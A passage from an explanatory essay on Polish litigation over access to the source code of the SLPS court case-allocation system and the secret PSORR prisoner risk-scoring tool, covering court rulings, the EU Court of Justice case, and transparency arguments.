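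According to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, the court called source code "only a technical element of data processing", with no message about public matters. It reasoned that the code's main use is to express a program in a comprehensible form. But the applicant wanted exactly that, a comprehensible statement of what SLPS does. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected the "merely technical" argument about the algorithm in 2021, and the argument seems no better when applied to the code.

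The court also thought that copyright counted against treating the code as public information. But copyright restricts who may copy and publish a text, and has no bearing on what the text is about. Drawings for a new courthouse concern a public building even if the architect holds the copyright. Copyright could matter later, when the ministry decides how to release the code. If Software Interactive kept the rights in its part, the ministry might need the firm's consent to publish that part online. Letting an applicant read the code at the ministry would avoid most of the problem.

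A more serious argument was that disclosure could help an outsider interfere with draws and so limit judicial independence. The court made this argument about the algorithm, which the ministry has since published, but the argument is stronger for the code. Source code can contain mistakes that a description of the algorithm wouldn't reveal, such as a form that accepts commands it should reject, or a password that a programmer forgot to remove. An attacker who found one might be able to change a judge's load or keep a judge out of a draw. The worry was reasonable, because SLPS had not yet had a full security test when the court ruled.

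Knowing the code would not by itself let anyone predict a draw. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows the formula and that value can work out the whole series in advance. SLPS uses a hardware generator instead, so its code would show how it uses each number but not what the next number will be.

Keeping the code secret also offers little protection against the people critics of SLPS suspected most. The ministry's staff and contractors can access the code anyway, and a clerk doesn't need it to swap the covers of two files. A sensible compromise would be for the ministry to carry out a security review, publish the parts that assign cases, and withhold passwords and connection details.

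Finally, the court left oversight to professionals, either auditors within the administration or outside bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office. The audit of SLPS partly supports this view. The auditors questioned officials and examined contracts and databases that no campaign group could have accessed, and they found serious faults. But their audit ended in April 2020, more than two years after the launch, and the ministry has changed the program many times since. The court's argument would also leave little within the scope of the access law, because official bodies inspect most of what a government does. Watchdog Polska replied that the right to public information exists so that citizens can exercise this oversight too.

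### What a reader of the code could find

Watchdog Polska expected the code to help specialists judge whether the draw is fair and safe from manipulation.

An expert with the source code could check, for example, whether SLPS draws its random numbers from a large enough range and shuffles the pool of judges correctly. SLPS divides a random number by the size of the pool and uses the remainder to pick a position. If the numbers ran only from 0 to 9 and the pool had three judges, four of the numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9) would leave a remainder of 0, three would leave 1 and three would leave 2. The first position would then be picked 40 per cent of the time instead of 33. If the numbers ran up to a million, the difference would be negligible. Because SLPS shuffles the pool beforehand, even a badly chosen range would favour nobody unless the shuffle was faulty too.

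The code would probably be more useful for the load calculations, where SLPS made most of its known errors. It would also show what the program does in a division with only two available judges, which the ministry's 2021 description left unclear.

The source code would help less with the suspicion that Watchdog Polska cites as a reason for wanting it. SLPS allegedly drew the same judge repeatedly for cases involving Krystyna Pawłowicz, a member of parliament who later became a Constitutional Tribunal judge. Watchdog Polska doesn't give the number of cases or available judges, so readers can't calculate the odds from its account. The code might contain an instruction that favours one judge, but it would not show changed settings, repeated draws or, as Żankowski pointed out, a different program on the ministry's computer.

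### The 2022 judgment and the second refusal

Watchdog Polska says it won its case in 2022, after almost five years, but doesn't give the case number. The judgment is almost certainly III OSK 1189/21, which the Supreme Administrative Court delivered on 26 May 2022, four years and seven months after the request. The Provincial Administrative Court in Lublin cited this judgment and the 2021 one in its 2026 ruling on draw data, as case law on the SLPS algorithm and source code.

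The Supreme Administrative Court most likely held that the source code is public information. The ministry had refused to release the code on the ground that it was not public information, and Watchdog Polska says the ministry's next refusal gave a different reason. One would expect that change if the court had ruled this way.

Watchdog Polska does not name the new reason. Security and a contractor's trade secrets are both plausible, but it is unclear which ground the ministry chose, whether it still relies on it, or whether Watchdog Polska challenged it in court. In 2026, EU Law Radar still described the code as unpublished.

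Watchdog Polska sees the second refusal as an example of what is wrong with the access law. In comments sent to the United Nations in March 2022 for a review of Poland's human rights record, it had argued that a single request can lead to several lawsuits in a row, and that the information is out of date by the time the applicant wins. This is largely true of SLPS. The program was still in a pilot when Watchdog Polska asked for the code, and by June 2025 it had reached version 1.18. The early code would still be worth having because the published descriptions do not cover the draws of 2018.

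### What the EU Court of Justice decided

The Rowicz case raised a different issue, whether a court is lawful if nobody outside the ministry can inspect the program that picked one of its judges. The collegium of the Warsaw Regional Court had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS drew a replacement. On 26 February 2025 the Regional Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether a court with such a replacement judge was the independent and impartial tribunal "previously established by law" that EU law guarantees (Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie, 2025).

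The Warsaw court considered the release arbitrary and objected that the judge could not challenge it before an independent tribunal. It also objected that the minister had developed SLPS and written its rules, and that the program spread work unevenly. The court added that SLPS had assigned the new judge "without knowledge of the source code" by those affected, who could not verify how the algorithm worked or how vulnerable it was to errors and manipulation.

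EU Law Radar regards this last complaint as the most far-reaching. Courts normally presume that officials followed the rules, and a party can rebut the presumption with evidence. If the party cannot check a draw, the presumption becomes "unrebuttable by construction". This is a good argument, but EU Law Radar overstates how little the parties can see. It says the only public information is a notice in the Public Information Bulletin, but the ministry had published a full description of the algorithm there. With that description and the full draw report, a party can check the draw pool, though not the loads behind it.

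Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in the case, delivered his opinion on 19 March 2026. He thought the main problem was the first judge's release from the case. In his view, EU law rules out legislation that lets a collegium take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons, even if the judge agrees. He accepted random allocation by a number generator as long as safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He also thought a judge needs no separate right to sue over a reallocation if the court hearing the case can review whether the reallocation was lawful. He proposed no direct answer on the source code. EU Law Radar reads the opinion as making secrecy relevant only to whether the safeguards are adequate.

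The Court was not bound by this advice when it gave judgment on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court accepted the new panel as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, although the judge concerned had no remedy against the reassignment. It noted that the first judge had asked to be released, which makes the facts sound milder than they do in the Warsaw court's account. The Court also said that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary application and interference by unauthorised people.

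The holding reported by Rzeczpospolita includes no duty to publish source code. The Court accepted the panel even though the code was secret, so it would now be hard to argue that a draw is unlawful simply because the ministry has not published the code.

Campaigners can cite the Court's call for transparent rules, but the ministry can reply that the regulation and the published algorithm already meet it. The call may be more useful for challenging gaps in those rules. For example, the ministry's description sets no conditions for using the "Exclude from the draw" slider.

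None of this settles the dispute under Polish access law, because the ministry can break that law by withholding the code even when a panel is lawful.

### A secret score for prisoners

The ministry faces a similar lawsuit over the Pogłębiony System Oceny Ryzyka Recydywy (PSORR, roughly "in-depth system for assessing the risk of reoffending"). Prisons have been introducing the tool for more than a year. It is meant to make prisoners' assessments more uniform and objective than the forecasts prison staff used to write. Judges can take the result into account when deciding on early release or a break in a sentence.

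According to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajny algorytm ocenia więźniów. Eksperci mają wątpliwości* (2026), PSORR covers everyone with a prison sentence of at least three months. The officer responsible for the prisoner's rehabilitation, a psychologist and a security officer answer questions independently, and the system produces a score from 20 to 100 per cent. The factors include fixed ones, such as earlier convictions or a dysfunctional childhood home, and ones that can change, such as addiction, finances and behaviour. Staff make the first assessment within three months of the prisoner's arrival or of the judgment becoming final, and repeat it before decisions such as a first pass or parole.

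In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the ministry for the source code, the full list of factors and their weights. It also asked how often PSORR wrongly rates people as high or low risk, and which experts the ministry had consulted. The ministry did not provide the information, and in late July 2026 the foundation filed an inactivity complaint. By 12 October the regional administrative court in Warsaw had not set a hearing date.

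The foundation had good reason to ask for more than the code. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that a prisoner's score cannot fall below 20 per cent, whatever the prisoner does. Paweł Kobes of the University of Warsaw replies that the risk is never zero, partly because prison itself can demoralise people. The code would show how the program applies this minimum, but checking its accuracy requires data on what prisoners did after release. If the score is a probability of reoffending, about 40 of 200 released prisoners who scored 20 per cent should reoffend. If only 10 do, the minimum is too high for this group. Errors at the top of the scale are harder to count, because nobody can observe whether a prisoner kept inside on account of a high score would have reoffended if released.

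It is unclear whether the Helsinki Foundation relies on the SLPS judgments. In the arguments quoted by Spider's Web in *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie* (2026), it appeals to the right of defence, saying that prisoners and their lawyers cannot effectively contest a score without knowing how the program calculated it. It adds that an error can keep someone in prison needlessly or lead the program to suggest releasing someone too soon.

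The SLPS judgments would support its request. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court treated the algorithm as public partly because it directly affected people with court cases, and a risk score can affect a prisoner at least as directly. The ministry could answer that SLPS picks the judge, whereas PSORR only advises a judge. The difference is real, but the score is still part of how the prison service carries out a public task.

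The ministry could also argue that prisoners who knew the weights would learn to manipulate their scores. Prisoners might well try to impress the staff who assess them, but they cannot change their earlier convictions, and disclosure would do some good if the weights persuaded someone to get treatment for an addiction.
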